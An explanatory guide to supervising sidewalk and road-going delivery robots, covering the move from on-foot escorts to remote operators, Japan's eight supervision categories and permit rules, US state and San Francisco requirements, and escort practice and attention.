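# Supervising delivery robots on public streets, from on-site escorts to remote operation

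## The robots, their supervisors and the usual order of stages

Delivery robots are driverless machines that carry meals, groceries and parcels from a shop or depot to a customer. Companies that run them on public streets normally make one person responsible for each moving robot. As a deployment matures, that person tends to move from the street next to the robot, to some way behind it, and finally to a desk, watching it only through cameras.

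In one example delivery, a waist-high robot carries food from a restaurant to an apartment six blocks away. The route has one crossing with traffic lights, and a rental scooter lies across the sidewalk at the halfway point.

In the first arrangement, the robot has an *escort*, a person who stays near it on the street and can stop or move it. The escort walks a step or two away. When the robot stops at the scooter, the escort lifts the scooter aside and the trip continues. At the crossing, the escort watches for turning cars and can press the stop button before the robot leaves the curb.

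In the second stage, the escort follows from farther back, say thirty metres, and an operator in a control room watches the robot's cameras. The operator tries to steer round the scooter, and if the gap is too narrow, the escort walks up and moves it. At the crossing, the escort is too far away to reach the button in time, so safety there depends on the operator and the robot's own braking.

In the third stage, nobody from the company is on the street. The remote operator can steer the robot, ask a passer-by over the loudspeaker to move the scooter, or send a colleague in a van. Until one of these works, the robot stands on the sidewalk and people have to get around it.

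### Two families of robot

A *sidewalk robot* is a small delivery robot that travels at about walking pace where pedestrians walk. According to an older American brief, the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, most are roughly 60 to 107 centimetres tall and 60 wide, weigh 23 to 91 kilograms empty, carry 9 to 45 kilograms and travel at 2.4 to 5.6 km/h. Japanese law limits them to 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, with a top speed of 6 km/h, according to the Tokyo police (警視庁) in *令和５年４月１日から人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023). A robot within those limits follows much the same rules as a pedestrian, keeps to sidewalks and crosswalks, and must give way to people on foot.

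A *road-going robot* is a larger driverless delivery vehicle that travels in traffic lanes. The American brief's example is Nuro's R2, which shares the roadway with cars and so must meet federal vehicle safety rules or get an exemption. Some machines fall between categories, such as Refraction's REV-1, which ran in bicycle lanes at about 24 km/h with loads of up to 127 kilograms. In Japan, speed alone can bar a machine from the sidewalk. The National Police Agency's (警察庁) *時速６kmを超える搭乗型移動支援ロボットの歩道通行について* (2025) classed a ride-on device with a top speed of 10 km/h as a moped, which must use the roadway unless the police permit otherwise.

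Speed matters to a supervisor mainly because a robot keeps moving during any delay in control. A sidewalk robot at 6 km/h covers about 1.7 metres per second, while a road-going one at 40 km/h, an ordinary city speed for a car, covers about 11. If half a second passes between a hazard appearing on the operator's screen and the brake command reaching the machine, the sidewalk robot travels less than a metre before it begins to slow down, and the road-going one travels more than five.

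Both families use similar software. Cameras, lidar (laser ranging), radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nearby objects, satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the robot, and a planner chooses the path. On some models the planner also picks the shortest route based on current conditions. People handle whatever the software cannot resolve, such as an unfamiliar obstruction, and some tasks the robot physically cannot do. A small wheeled robot will struggle to press the button at a pedestrian crossing, and broken paving can leave it stuck across the only passable strip of sidewalk.

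### The four jobs of a supervisor

A robot's supervisor has to notice danger, stop the robot, move it out of the way, and deal with the public and the police. A person standing beside the robot can do all four, but some are harder to do remotely than others. Japanese police rules for trials on public roads are unusually explicit about these differences. 鹿児島県警察's *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いについて* (2023), a circular from the Kagoshima prefectural police, reproduces the rules in full.

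A remote operator relies on cameras and microphones to notice danger. The Kagoshima police require that the operator be able to grasp the robot's surroundings and the way ahead about as well as an ordinary pedestrian could. Because the view may be limited and signals take time to arrive, they also want the plan to include countermeasures, such as not running the robot in heavy rain or thick fog, or posting a guide on the street. Some systems allow the operator to look away. These must either alert the operator early enough to respond or stop the robot before it reaches a situation that needs a person.

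Distance affects *stopping* less, as long as the connection holds, because an operator can send the command from anywhere. Connections can fail, so the robot must also stop automatically once the response time passes a set limit. People nearby can press the emergency button, which Japanese regulations require to be easy to operate from both front and rear and to stand out in colour, according to the economy ministry's (経済産業省) *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*. A *safe stop* means that the robot halts by itself in a place where standing still does not endanger or block anyone. A robot that loses its signal and freezes halfway over a crosswalk has not made a safe stop, because it is in the way of cars.

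That makes *moving the robot* a separate job, and the one that most often needs somebody on the street. A remote operator can back the robot out of a doorway while its motors, cameras and connection all work, but if one of them fails, somebody has to go to the robot. The Kagoshima criteria therefore require a plan for moving a stopped robot to a safe place when the operator can no longer see through its cameras or control it. According to the American brief, a wheelchair user needs a width of at least three feet (about 90 centimetres), and a stalled robot can easily leave less than that on a narrow sidewalk until someone moves it.

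*Dealing with people* roughly means talking to them and helping them physically. A distant operator can talk, and the Kagoshima rules require a two-way voice link whenever no staff are near the robot. The police can also direct the operator. *遠隔操作者に対する指示の基準*, from the Osaka police (大阪府警察), lists the instructions officers give when a robot breaks the walking rules, such as to bring it back onto the sidewalk from the roadway or to use a nearby crosswalk. But a distant operator cannot physically help an injured person. After an accident the company must stop the robot, get help to the injured, make the road safe and report to the police. In a trial with a distant operator, it must also have people who can hurry to the scene if the police ask for them in an emergency.

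An *intervention* is any act by a supervisor that changes what the robot was doing, from pressing the button to steering round a scooter. The Kagoshima police require companies to record interventions by both operators and escorts, along with sensor data and communication logs, so that investigators can work out the cause of an accident. A company can also use these records to see how often its robots still need a person, if it knows how far or how long the robots ran while the records were kept.

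### Operators, escorts and the word "remote"

The *operator* is the person responsible for a robot while it runs, whether near it or far away. Under the Kagoshima circular, the operator has the legal duties of a driver. A company may name several operators for a trial, but each running robot has exactly one at any moment, and helpers work under that person's direction. An escort is the person walking beside a robot, who may be its operator or a helper whose operator sits in an office five kilometres away. The distinction determines who decides whether the robot enters a crossing. If a company leaves it vague, the escort and the operator may each rely on the other to decide.

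When a robot travels on the road, a *chase vehicle*, a crewed car that follows the robot and keeps it in sight, replaces the escort on foot. The crew and the escort both work by *line of sight*, meaning they see the robot directly rather than through a camera.

Distant supervision takes three forms, which people often confuse. *Remote monitoring* means watching a robot through cameras, microphones and status data from a place where the supervisor cannot see it directly. In *remote assistance*, a distant person answers the robot's request or approves a manoeuvre, and the robot does the driving. At the crossing in the example above, the robot would wait at the curb and request a decision, the operator would check the camera image and approve, and the robot would cross by itself. *Remote driving* means a distant person steers and brakes the robot continuously. For vehicles subject to Japan's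 vehicle safety standards, the transport ministry's (国土交通省) *歩行型ロボットの公道実証実験について* (2026) describes what can stand in for a driver on board: monitors showing the view ahead and around, a steering wheel, an accelerator pedal, switches for wipers and lights, and a speed limit that allows for the signal delay.

A dropped connection affects the three forms differently. A supervisor who is only monitoring can no longer see what is happening, while the robot continues or stops according to its own rules. A robot waiting for assistance keeps waiting. A remotely driven robot loses its driver while it is moving.

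Japanese rules define "remote operation" broadly, to cover any command sent to the robot over a communication link from a position away from it. A person five metres behind the robot with a handheld controller is therefore operating it remotely, even with the robot in line of sight.

### Eight Japanese categories of supervision

The Japanese police sort robots by how people watch and control them. In *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験の取扱いについて* (2026), the National Police Agency (警察庁) still presented its April 2023 criteria as being in force. The annex to the Kagoshima circular sets out the eight categories, which run from full autonomy (1) to a person beside the robot (8). The table below starts with category 8.

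| Category | Arrangement | Monitoring | Manual control | Escort | Autonomous travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Person within about 1 to 2 metres, able to stop the robot at once; the robot counts as a pedestrian | Close | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| 7 | Manual driving within sight | Close | Yes, in line of sight | Not applicable | No |
| 6 | Autonomous travel with a supervisor in sight | Close | Yes, in line of sight | Not applicable | Yes |
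| 5 | Manual driving from out of sight | Remote | Yes, from out of sight | Yes, as a rule | No |
| 4 | Autonomous travel with a distant operator and an escort | Remote | Yes, from out of sight | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Autonomous travel with a distant operator only | Remote | Yes, from out of sight | No | Yes |
| 2 | Nearly full autonomy; the operator has at least a brake | Remote or close | No | Not needed | Yes |
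| 1 | Full autonomy with nobody watching | None | No | Not needed | Yes |

The monitoring column records where the operator is. In close monitoring, the operator can see the robot and checks its surroundings by eye and ear. In remote monitoring, the operator is out of sight of the robot and relies on video and sound. Manual control means a person can drive the robot forwards and backwards, turn it, change its speed and stop it. In categories 3, 4 and 6, a person can take manual control when the software needs help, and in 5 and 7 a person drives the robot manually all the time.

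The escort column covers only staff other than the operator, so it does not apply to categories 6 to 8, where the operator is already on site. Category 5 includes the words "as a rule" because a robot must stop in a safe place when its signal lags or drops, so a company may do without the escort only where a halted robot would be safe at any point on the route. The last column shows whether the software drives at all.

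The table omits two distinctions that matter when planning a deployment. It has no separate category for remote assistance, so category 3 includes both operators who only approve crossings and operators who take the controls at every corner. It also doesn't record how far the escort is from the robot. The second arrangement in the opening example, with a distant operator and an escort thirty metres back, falls in category 4, and would still do so if the escort were at the robot's side.

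The same National Police Agency slides explain that vehicles developed for the roadway generally fall outside these criteria, but the columns still help describe them. A chase car provides close monitoring if its crew is responsible for the robot and can stop it. If the responsible person sits in a control room, the crew are escorts.

### From the sidewalk to the control room

A company usually starts by testing a sidewalk robot on a closed site, in situations it expects the robot to meet on the street. The robot then goes onto the street with an escort beside it, who is usually also the operator (category 8 or 6 in Japanese terms). Next the company adds a distant operator and keeps the escort (category 4), so two people watch one robot for a time. The escort drops back, or waits only at the difficult crossings, and finally leaves (category 3). The company raises the *supervision ratio*,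 the number of robots that one operator supervises at once, only after the escort has left. Road-going robots go through similar stages, with a chase vehicle instead of an escort.

Each step applies only within an *operating domain*, meaning the places, hours, weather and traffic in which the robot is approved to run. A robot that has reached category 3 on a quiet campus by day may need an escort again on a shopping street after dark.

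A company gathers evidence for a step through *exposure*, measured in hours, distance or crossings. In Japan, 240 hours in category 8 is the normal preparation for trials with a legally small robot. The choice of unit affects what an exposure figure shows. Sasaki (佐々木), in *歩道走行型ロボットの社会実装に向けた公道実証実験の推進*, reports that 16 wheeled robots made more than 100 runs in category 8 in Tokyo's Odaiba district between October 2025 and March 2026, counting one robot out on one day as one run. A twenty-minute outing would therefore count the same as an eight-hour one, and the total doesn't show how many streets the robots crossed.

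The order is more a habit of the industry and its regulators than a fixed rule. At a government working group in April 2026, a member asked whether the police could permit trials of walking robots in stages. The police had so far allowed these robots only behind cones or ropes. The National Police Agency answered that staged trials were already possible. It said a company could first run a robot behind barriers and then, once it had shown objectively that the robot was safe, among pedestrians. The agency added that it was considering more specific criteria (Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform (規制改革推進会議), *デジタル・ＡＩワーキング・グループ（第９回）議事録*, 2026).

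Some firms start with remote driving and no escort, as the sidewalk-robot company Coco did. A person steers the whole way at first, and software takes over the easier stretches as it improves. The firm avoids paying escorts, but it needs roughly one driver per moving robot at the start and depends on the connection from the first trip. Under the Japanese criteria, this is category 5, in which the company would still need an escort unless the robot could safely halt anywhere on its route.

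## Choosing the first arrangement and getting permission

To choose a first arrangement, a planner starts by walking the route and noting what could go wrong at each point. The planner then compares how soon someone could get hurt or stuck there with how soon the nearest responsible person could do something about it. Where help would come too late, either the robot must cope by itself or someone must be close by.

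### Four hazards on the route

*Collisions* leave the least time to react. If a child runs out of a doorway two metres ahead of a sidewalk robot travelling at 6 km/h, the robot reaches the child in 1.2 seconds. If an escort beside it takes one second to press the button, and the robot then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops after about 2 metres, which is barely enough. With a remote operator who reacts as quickly but has half a second of signal delay, it needs almost 3 metres. In the worst cases, safety depends on the robot's own sensors and brakes. An escort helps more with hazards that build up over several seconds, such as a car that starts to turn across the crossing while the robot is still at the curb.

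A stalled robot 70 centimetres wide can block a wheelchair user, who needs 90 centimetres to pass, unless the sidewalk has at least 160 centimetres clear. The planner should therefore measure the narrowest points with bins and café tables in place. In their circular, the Kagoshima police tell companies to have the robot wait before a narrow stretch until people have come through, or back up if it meets someone there.

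The size of the delivery area determines how soon a colleague can reach a stalled robot. Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization and the economy ministry estimate in their handbook *自動配送ロボット活用の手引き* (2024) that a robot averaging 4 km/h can serve customers about 1 kilometre away within 15 minutes. A colleague walking from the shop at 5 km/h would need 12 minutes to reach a robot at the edge of that area. That wait may be tolerable on a wide sidewalk, but not where the robot blocks the only way past.

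*If a robot stalls in a crossing*, there is no time for a colleague to come from the shop. At 6 km/h a robot needs 12 seconds to cross a 20-metre road, and if it stops halfway, the lights may change within seconds. If the remote operator cannot drive it out, an escort can at least signal to drivers and try to push it clear. The planner should find out in advance whether one person can move the robot, because few people can lift a 70-kilogram machine with locked wheels.

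A robot can lose its signal anywhere along the route. It can halt if it is on a wide sidewalk, but on a crossing it should be able to reach the far side without help before stopping. NEDO and the ministry advise companies to check the connection on site before settling the route. It makes sense to check at the busiest hour, when many phones share the network, and to mark the weak spots on the same map as the crossings.

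Results from four American pilots suggest which of these problems a new service will meet most often. *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022) describes trials of Kiwibot's robots in San José, Pittsburgh, Detroit and Miami-Dade County. Researchers at the University of Oregon counted 3,000 completed trips without a reported pedestrian safety incident. When the robots struggled, the cause was often an overgrown tree or a blocked or broken sidewalk. Some could not cross Detroit's wide streets before the light turned red, and in Pittsburgh snow, poor light and bad paving caused trouble.

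The 3,000 trips without an incident are limited evidence of safety. Even with perfect reporting, they are compatible with a true rate of about one incident in 1,000 trips, and a count of completed trips may leave out trips where a robot got stuck and never arrived. The list of obstacles is more useful to planners because they can see most of the obstacles by walking the route.

### Why the two families start differently

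A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so speed affects it more than weight does. World Journal (世界新聞網), in *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路 引發公共安全爭議* (2026), gives weights for three robots in or on their way to San José: 100 pounds (45 kg) for Coco's sidewalk robot when empty, 161 pounds (73 kg) for Serve Robotics' robot, and 350 pounds (159 kg) for Dot, which the delivery company DoorDash plans to run in bicycle lanes. The last two rows of the table are calculations for comparison. One assumes Dot travels at an ordinary city speed for cars, and the other assumes a road-going robot weighs a round 1,000 kg, about as much as a small car.

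| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco sidewalk robot | 45 kg | 6 km/h | 63 joules |
| Serve sidewalk robot | 73 kg | 6 km/h | 101 joules |
| Dot, if driven at city car speed | 159 kg | 40 km/h (25 mph) | 9,900 joules |
| Assumed road-going robot | 1,000 kg | 40 km/h (25 mph) | 62,000 joules |

The Serve robot carries about as much kinetic energy as an adult walking briskly. The assumed road-going robot carries some 600 times as much, or 45 times as much per kilogram. Hitting a wall at 6 km/h is like falling from 14 centimetres, and at 40 km/h it is like falling from more than 6 metres.

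Stopping distance also grows with speed. With a one-second reaction and the same braking as before, a road-going robot at 40 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop, compared with about 2 metres for the sidewalk robot. Nobody on foot can keep pace with it, and anyone who tried would be in traffic.

It is therefore sensible to start a sidewalk robot with an escort within arm's reach when its route is untried and includes a crossing. A company that starts without escorts, as Coco did, relies on the connection and the motors working at every crossing. For a road-going robot, the nearest equivalent is a crewed chase vehicle. It can shield a stalled robot from traffic and bring someone to it within seconds, but it cannot prevent a sudden collision, so the company needs much stronger evidence about the robot's own braking before its first trip on a public road.

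### Japan's permit for trials

The law may require more or less supervision than the route needs. Japan has one procedure for trials and another for small robots in regular service.

Under Article 77 of Japan's Road Traffic Act, anyone who wants to use a road in a way that markedly affects ordinary traffic needs a permit from the chief of the local police station. Prefectural rules include robot trials among these uses because, according to the National Police Agency's account of 30 April 2026, the technology has not yet proved safe. The chief must grant the permit if the trial is unlikely to obstruct traffic, if permit conditions would remove the risk, or if some obstruction is unavoidable for reasons of public interest or social custom.

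The company first discusses its plan with the police, who advise on safety measures, and then applies for permission. The police normally review the papers within a week. They attach conditions suited to the robot, place and hours, and then usually check the robot on the road before the trial begins. The plan must state who does what and show that the operators have had training and that the connection generally holds along the route.

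A permit normally lasts up to six months. The Kagoshima circular allows a station chief to set a longer term after consulting the prefectural traffic regulation division. A company that renews a trial has to resubmit only the documents that have changed.

Larger and faster robots face extra conditions, which depend on what the machine is built to do rather than on how fast the company plans to run it:

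| Robot | Where the trial may take place |
|---|---|
| Longer than 120 cm or wider than 70 cm | Sidewalk at least about 3 m wide, with about 2 m left free outside the trial area |
| Able to exceed 6 km/h | The same widths, and at most 120 pedestrians and bicycles per metre of width in the busiest hour |
| Able to exceed 10 km/h | Only where fences, cone bars or the like physically keep the public out |

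On a sidewalk exactly 3 metres wide, the flow limit is 360 people and bicycles an hour, or six a minute. Many residential streets would meet this limit, but a station forecourt would not. The National Police Agency applies the same width and flow figures to ride-on robots, and for those robots it also rules out hours when many small children are likely to be about. A planner of delivery trials could sensibly adopt that condition too.

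Under the eight categories, a permit does not always require an escort. Keeping the public away from a robot can also replace closer supervision. In two trials of walking robots in Aichi prefecture in 2024, the organisers used cones to keep other people away. In one, an operator drove the robot by hand on a sidewalk. The other tested autonomous travel and crossing at a crosswalk in a terminal's drop-off lane.

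If the robot legally counts as a vehicle, the company also has to deal with the transport ministry. The ministry can relax every vehicle safety standard except those on exhaust and noise, in return for measures such as a speed limit, a fixed route and an emergency stop button.

### Japan's notification for small robots

Since 1 April 2023 a company has been able to run a small remotely operated robot by notifying the prefectural public safety commission, which oversees the police. The law calls such a robot a *remotely operated small vehicle* (遠隔操作型小型車). It must stay within the size and speed limits described earlier, 120 by 70 by 120 centimetres and 6 km/h. According to the economy ministry's summary, the height excludes sensors and cameras, and the robot must have an electric motor, have no dangerous sharp edges, and be incapable of exceeding the speed limit.

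The notification has to arrive at least a week before the first trip. In it the company states:

- where the robot will run, with a sketch map
- where the remote operators sit, how to reach them, and what equipment and staff they have
- what the robot carries and how
- the robot's size, motor and top speed, and the position of its emergency stop

It also attaches evidence of the robot's construction and performance, in practice a certificate from the Robot Delivery Association (ロボットデリバリー協会), an industry body. According to the NEDO handbook, the association was the only organisation carrying out these reviews in 2024. Its standard requires the maker to assess risks, and covers remote monitoring, collision avoidance, controls and brakes. The commission then issues a number, which the company displays on the robot.

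The Road Traffic Act does not require an escort for these robots. The remote operator must handle the controls reliably and run the robot at a speed and in a manner that does not endanger others. If the robot causes serious danger or obstruction and immediate action is needed, the police may stop or move it themselves. The commission can inspect the company's offices, and after a violation it can suspend the service until the company corrects the problem.

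A company can use the two procedures in sequence. A new robot first collects its 240 hours in category 8, if the prefectural police agree that it belongs there. The company then gets a permit for a trial with a remote operator, and notifies the commission once the robot has its certificate. The notification has no six-month limit, so a company that plans to operate long term has good reason to design its robot to the small dimensions from the start.

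There is no notification procedure for larger delivery robots on the roadway. *自動配送ロボットの社会実装に向けて* (2025), published by the economy ministry, sets out a working group's ideas for robots up to 2.5 metres long that would travel at about 20 km/h, with concentrated trials planned until about fiscal 2027. Until the rules change, each such trial needs its own permit and, where necessary, its own relaxation of the vehicle standards.

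### Who must be present under American rules

State legislatures in the United States set most of the rules for *personal delivery devices*, their term for small cargo robots that use sidewalks and crosswalks. Most of the laws below require a person who can supervise the robot but do not specify where that person must be.

The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* has the weakest wording. It lets a company run a device if one of its agents "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it. Read literally, "or" allows an agent who can watch the device but cannot control it, and "capable" allows one who is not watching at the moment. The Texas Legislature uses nearly the same words. The Iowa Legislature uses "and" instead of "or", so somebody must be able to both monitor the device and control it remotely while it is running.

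North Carolina's statute, as FindLaw reproduced it in 2023, requires monitoring by an operator who can take remote control of the device. Virginia's first law likewise required active control or monitoring, according to Lane Powell's *Autonomous Delivery Robots*. Maryland allows "active or passive" monitoring, but the company must give counties and municipalities 30 days' notice and obey their local laws, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *personal delivery devices*.

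| Place | Supervision the rule asks for | Person on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Texas | Somebody able to monitor or control | No |
| Iowa | Somebody able to monitor and remotely control | No |
| North Carolina | An operator who monitors and can take remote control | No |
| Virginia (first law) | An operator who actively controls or monitors | No |
| Maryland | Active or passive control or monitoring | No |
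| San Francisco (testing only) | An operator within 30 feet throughout | Yes |
| Japan, notification | A declared remote operator | No |
| Japan, trial permit | Depends on the category of supervision | Sometimes |

The list is a sample, and the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center found that some states do require a person on hand to intervene immediately. It also found that most states let the robots travel at around 10 mph on sidewalks, with weight limits between 80 and 1,000 pounds, and that several don't count the cargo toward the limit. A 1,000-pound robot at 10 mph would have about 4,500 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 45 times as much as the Serve robot at walking pace. In a Japanese trial, the same robot would have to run behind barriers because it would be traveling at 16 km/h.

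San Francisco is the clearest case of a rule that keeps a person on the street. Section 794 of the San Francisco Public Works Code requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet (about 9 metres) of the robot "for the entire duration of the Testing". San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* repeats the rule in its summary for applicants. The permit covers only testing, at no more than 3 mph, in zones set aside for production, design and repair and away from the streets with the worst injury records. The sidewalk must have an effective width of six feet or otherwise leave room for people with disabilities.

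In San Francisco, each company may test up to three robots, with a limit of nine citywide. A permit lasts 180 days and the city can extend it twice by 90 days, so a first permit lasts at most 360 days. Before each extension, the company must hand over its data and describe any safety incidents. However good the data are, the code has no later stage that allows the operator to supervise from further away. The city still publishes a procedure for appealing decisions on these permits (City of San Francisco, copy of June 2026).

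Other cities, including Chicago, have added their own pilots. Nearby San Mateo County has also chosen on-site supervision, but for robots inside businesses. According to the National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!*, the county's ordinance, effective 29 October 2026, requires a trained supervisor on the premises while a robot works in an area open to the public. The ordinance does not cover sidewalks, but it may matter to a company whose robots drive into a shop to load.

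### Fixing the supervision or fixing the result

Legislators disagree about whether the law should specify how companies supervise their robots, as San Francisco does by requiring an operator within 30 feet, or only require a safe result and let each company decide how to achieve it.

A prescribed distance is easy to enforce because an inspector can see whether somebody is there without having to judge any software. It can also make a trial politically possible. San Francisco's supervisors considered banning delivery robots before they settled on permits. KTVU's *SF's Proposed ban on delivery robots dropped in favor of permit program* reported that both a Teamsters union council and Marble, a local robot maker, supported the change. Marble was much better off with a heavily restricted permit than with no access.

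But 30 feet is a poor match for the hazards. A person running at 3 metres per second needs about three seconds to cover that distance, which is fast enough to help a robot stalled in a crossing but too slow to reach the stop button before a collision. The rule also costs the same on a quiet street as on a busy one. In the long run it rules out a commercial service because, as Japan's economy ministry notes, one person per robot saves little labour, since a human courier is faster than a robot moving at 6 km/h.

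Arizona's approach avoids all of this but has the opposite weakness. A company can meet the wording of the law with one distracted employee, and the authorities may find out only after an accident. Japan's notification requires more, but much of the checking falls to an industry association whose members include robot companies. That arrangement is quick and involves people who understand the machines, though it is fair to ask how often the association has turned a member down.

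The Japanese rule for manual driving from out of sight looks like the best of these designs because it exempts routes where the robot can always stop safely, so an escort is required only where stopping could be dangerous. A police officer can check whether a route qualifies by walking it and considering what would happen if the robot stopped at each point, which is far easier than judging whether its software is good enough. The rule deals with lost signals and stalls but does little about collisions.

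Some companies run robots before local rules exist. In August 2026, Coco had 20 robots delivering meals in downtown San José and Serve had recently started there, both under informal understandings with the city. Officials called it a learning phase and expected to propose formal rules in the autumn. They planned to require a permit, proof of insurance, and a promise to cover the city's legal costs and liability. Sheri Burns, a disability advocate who formerly ran the Silicon Valley Independent Living Center, worried mainly about people who use wheelchairs and walkers, though she also thought the robots could make grocery delivery easier for residents with limited mobility. None of the three planned requirements sets a time limit for someone to reach a robot that is blocking a wheelchair user's way.

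## Escorting a sidewalk robot on foot

In two districts of Seoul, field operators set up delivery robots in the morning, drive them by hand to their waiting spots, follow them when orders come in and take them back to charge at five o'clock. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, observed the operators doing this work with a smartphone and a handheld controller, which they used to change routes, adjust speed and deal with faults. After deliveries, the operators photographed the robot's dashboard to record figures such as the distance travelled.

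The escort should begin that routine by checking the stop controls, pressing each one once and trying the wireless stop from the greatest distance at which anyone will rely on it that day.

*From Concept to Reality* (Thiel, Ziegenbein and colleagues, 2023) describes the controls on a robot that Hamburg University of Technology ran on sidewalks in Lauenburg, a German town on the Elbe. The permit required trained staff to supervise the robot constantly. The robot has a stop button on top, and the escort wears another. Either button cuts power to the motors and clamps the mechanical brakes. The escort also carries a modified game controller with a dead man's switch, a button that works only while held down. Pressing it immediately puts the robot under manual control, and releasing it brakes the robot at 3.5 metres per second squared. The team found no wireless stop certified to ISO 26262, the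 car industry's standard for electronic safety systems.

Using the emergency stop in a crossing locks the robot's wheels and leaves it in front of traffic. An escort should use it there only if the robot is about to hit someone or roll into danger, and otherwise drive the robot to the far curb with the controller.

### From the shop to the customer

On an ordinary stretch of sidewalk, the best place for the escort is beside the robot, on the side nearest the road. The Hamburg robot looked for obstacles that stick up from the ground, so it could not detect a curb from above, and it could behave unpredictably when it lost track of its position. An escort on the road side can catch it if it drifts toward the edge. Walking directly behind the robot is a bad idea. In a British street video, a robot braked abruptly while crossing floor markings, and the pedestrian following it nearly tripped.

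Before the robot leaves the curb at a crossing, the escort has to check that enough of the green phase remains and then look for turning cars. If the robot sets off when it shouldn't, the escort stops it within the first half metre. Once it is well into the road, it is usually safest to keep it moving, with the escort on the side the cars are coming from.

In a narrow passage, there isn't enough room for the escort to walk beside the robot. The escort goes ahead to check for people coming the other way and, if there are any, holds the robot at the last wide spot. The robot should go through slowly because nobody is beside its stop button.

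When the robot gets stuck, the escort first makes sure people can get past, then lets the robot or the remote operator try to free it, and pushes or lifts it only if that fails. Small things cause many of these stops. In Seoul, tactile paving, drainage grates and slight inclines disrupted the robots' paths, and some robots stalled on sidewalk ramps.

The public also takes up the escort's time. People ask what the robot is carrying, and some touch it. The Seoul operators avoided much of this by wearing casual clothes and face masks. When a customer came to collect an order, they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer struggled. An escort should stop the robot before talking to people, or hand them a card and keep walking.

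### Three distances

In guidance from November 2024, police in Shimane Prefecture, Japan, treat a person as being away from a robot once they are too far to stop it immediately. This distance is generally more than 1 to 2 metres, depending on the machine's performance. Under the guidance, a device that can only stop the robot from a distance does not make it a remotely operated vehicle, because someone must also be able to drive it remotely.

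A robot moving at 6 km/h travels 2.5 metres in the 1.5 seconds an escort takes to notice a problem and act. Braking at the Hamburg robot's 3.5 metres per second squared adds 0.4 metres, so the robot stops after 2.9 metres. If the wireless stop works, this distance is the same however far away the escort is, though each tenth of a second of radio delay adds 17 centimetres. If it fails, the escort has to catch up with the robot to press its stop button. The table assumes that the escort keeps pace with the robot during the 1.5 seconds and then runs at 3 metres per second to reach the button.

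| Escort's distance from the button | Robot travels if the wireless stop works | Robot travels if it fails | Time to reach a robot that has already stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach (1 to 2 m) | 2.9 m | 2.9 m | 1.5 s |
| 3 m | 2.9 m | 6.6 m | 2.5 s |
| 10 m | 2.9 m | 15.4 m | 4.8 s |

An escort within arm's reach of the robot can stop it by pressing a button, without relying on a radio link. From a few metres away, the escort needs the radio for anything urgent but can see the robot and the traffic in front of it at the same time. At 10 metres or more, the escort mostly helps after a problem has occurred, for example by freeing a stalled robot or holding back cars. On a busy sidewalk, other people will also step between the escort and the robot. Panasonic used stages of 5 and 10 metres in Fujisawa, and San Francisco's 30 feet (about 9 metres) is close to the second.

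Greater distances are much more acceptable if the robot stops by itself whenever it loses the transmitter's signal. Without this feature, an escort whose transmitter battery dies may have to run 15 metres to catch the robot. The feature also causes some needless stops, a few of them in crossings. A company that lets escorts walk farther away without it should at least test the wireless stop on the real street at the busiest hour.

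### Attention and timing

An escort has little to do when the robot works well. In *Ottonomy Develops Autonomous Robots for Indoor and Outdoor Deliveries* (Demaitre, 2021), Ritukar Vijay, chief executive of the robot maker Ottonomy, said that his first trials in late 2020 used a wireless emergency stop and that there was "not one instance of needing it". This is the company's own account and includes no hours or distances. If it is accurate, his staff also got no practice using the stop in a real emergency. Vijay called supervised autonomy "tricky" because the person on duty has to stay alert continuously.

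In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch faults that automation misses. Across two experiments, 40 people used a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The software was equally reliable throughout for some participants and switched between good and poor every ten minutes for others. People caught about a third of the missed faults with the consistent software and about four-fifths with the variable software, a difference that emerged after roughly 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they did it well with either kind of software.

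The percentages don't carry over to a sidewalk, because the participants sat at a screen and faced far more faults per hour than a decent delivery robot produces, while an escort walks in the open and can see the machine itself. The effect of having other work probably does carry over. People in the simulator watched well until they also had to steer, and an escort always has something else to do. Cheon and Shin describe having this problem themselves in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025), an earlier paper from what appears to be the same Seoul fieldwork. They found it harder than it seemed to follow the robot's surroundings while also keeping track of changing lights and pedestrians who might run into the street. They were also taking notes, as an escort with a log has to do, and they recommend working with several people.

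Two escorts are therefore worth the money for the first days on a new route, with one watching the robot and the other the traffic. Later, the company can rotate escorts through shorter turns. It can also run drills in which the remote operator makes the robot do something wrong without warning, on an empty stretch of the route, and times the escort's response. The drills add some of the variety that kept the simulator participants alert, and they replace the assumed 1.5 seconds with a measured response time.

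Even an attentive escort has trouble judging when to intervene. Suppose the robot normally brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stops half a metre short of a person. At 6 km/h, it starts braking about 1.9 metres from the person, but the escort needs 2.9 metres to stop it. An escort who waits to see whether the robot will brake is therefore too late. To be sure of stopping it in time, the escort has to intervene about a metre before the robot would normally start braking.

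Most escorts tend to step in either too early or too late. Stepping in early fills the records with interventions the robot didn't need, and nobody finds out what it would have done. Escorts who trust the robot step in late, and they get later the longer it behaves well. A company can reduce this problem by making the robot slow down earlier while it is under escort. If it normally begins to slow at 4 metres, an escort who notices that it hasn't slowed can still stop it with about a metre to spare.

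### What an escort does to the evidence

An escorted trial looks safer than the service that follows it because the escort changes how people behave around the robot. Drivers can see an adult over the bonnet of a parked car when they could not see a knee-high robot, and they may stop for the person. Pedestrians looking at their phones may steer round an adult but walk into a robot. People are also less likely to open the robot's lid when its escort is standing there. However, passers-by don't tend to help a robot that has an employee next to it, so the robot may look more dependent on staff than it would be without an escort.

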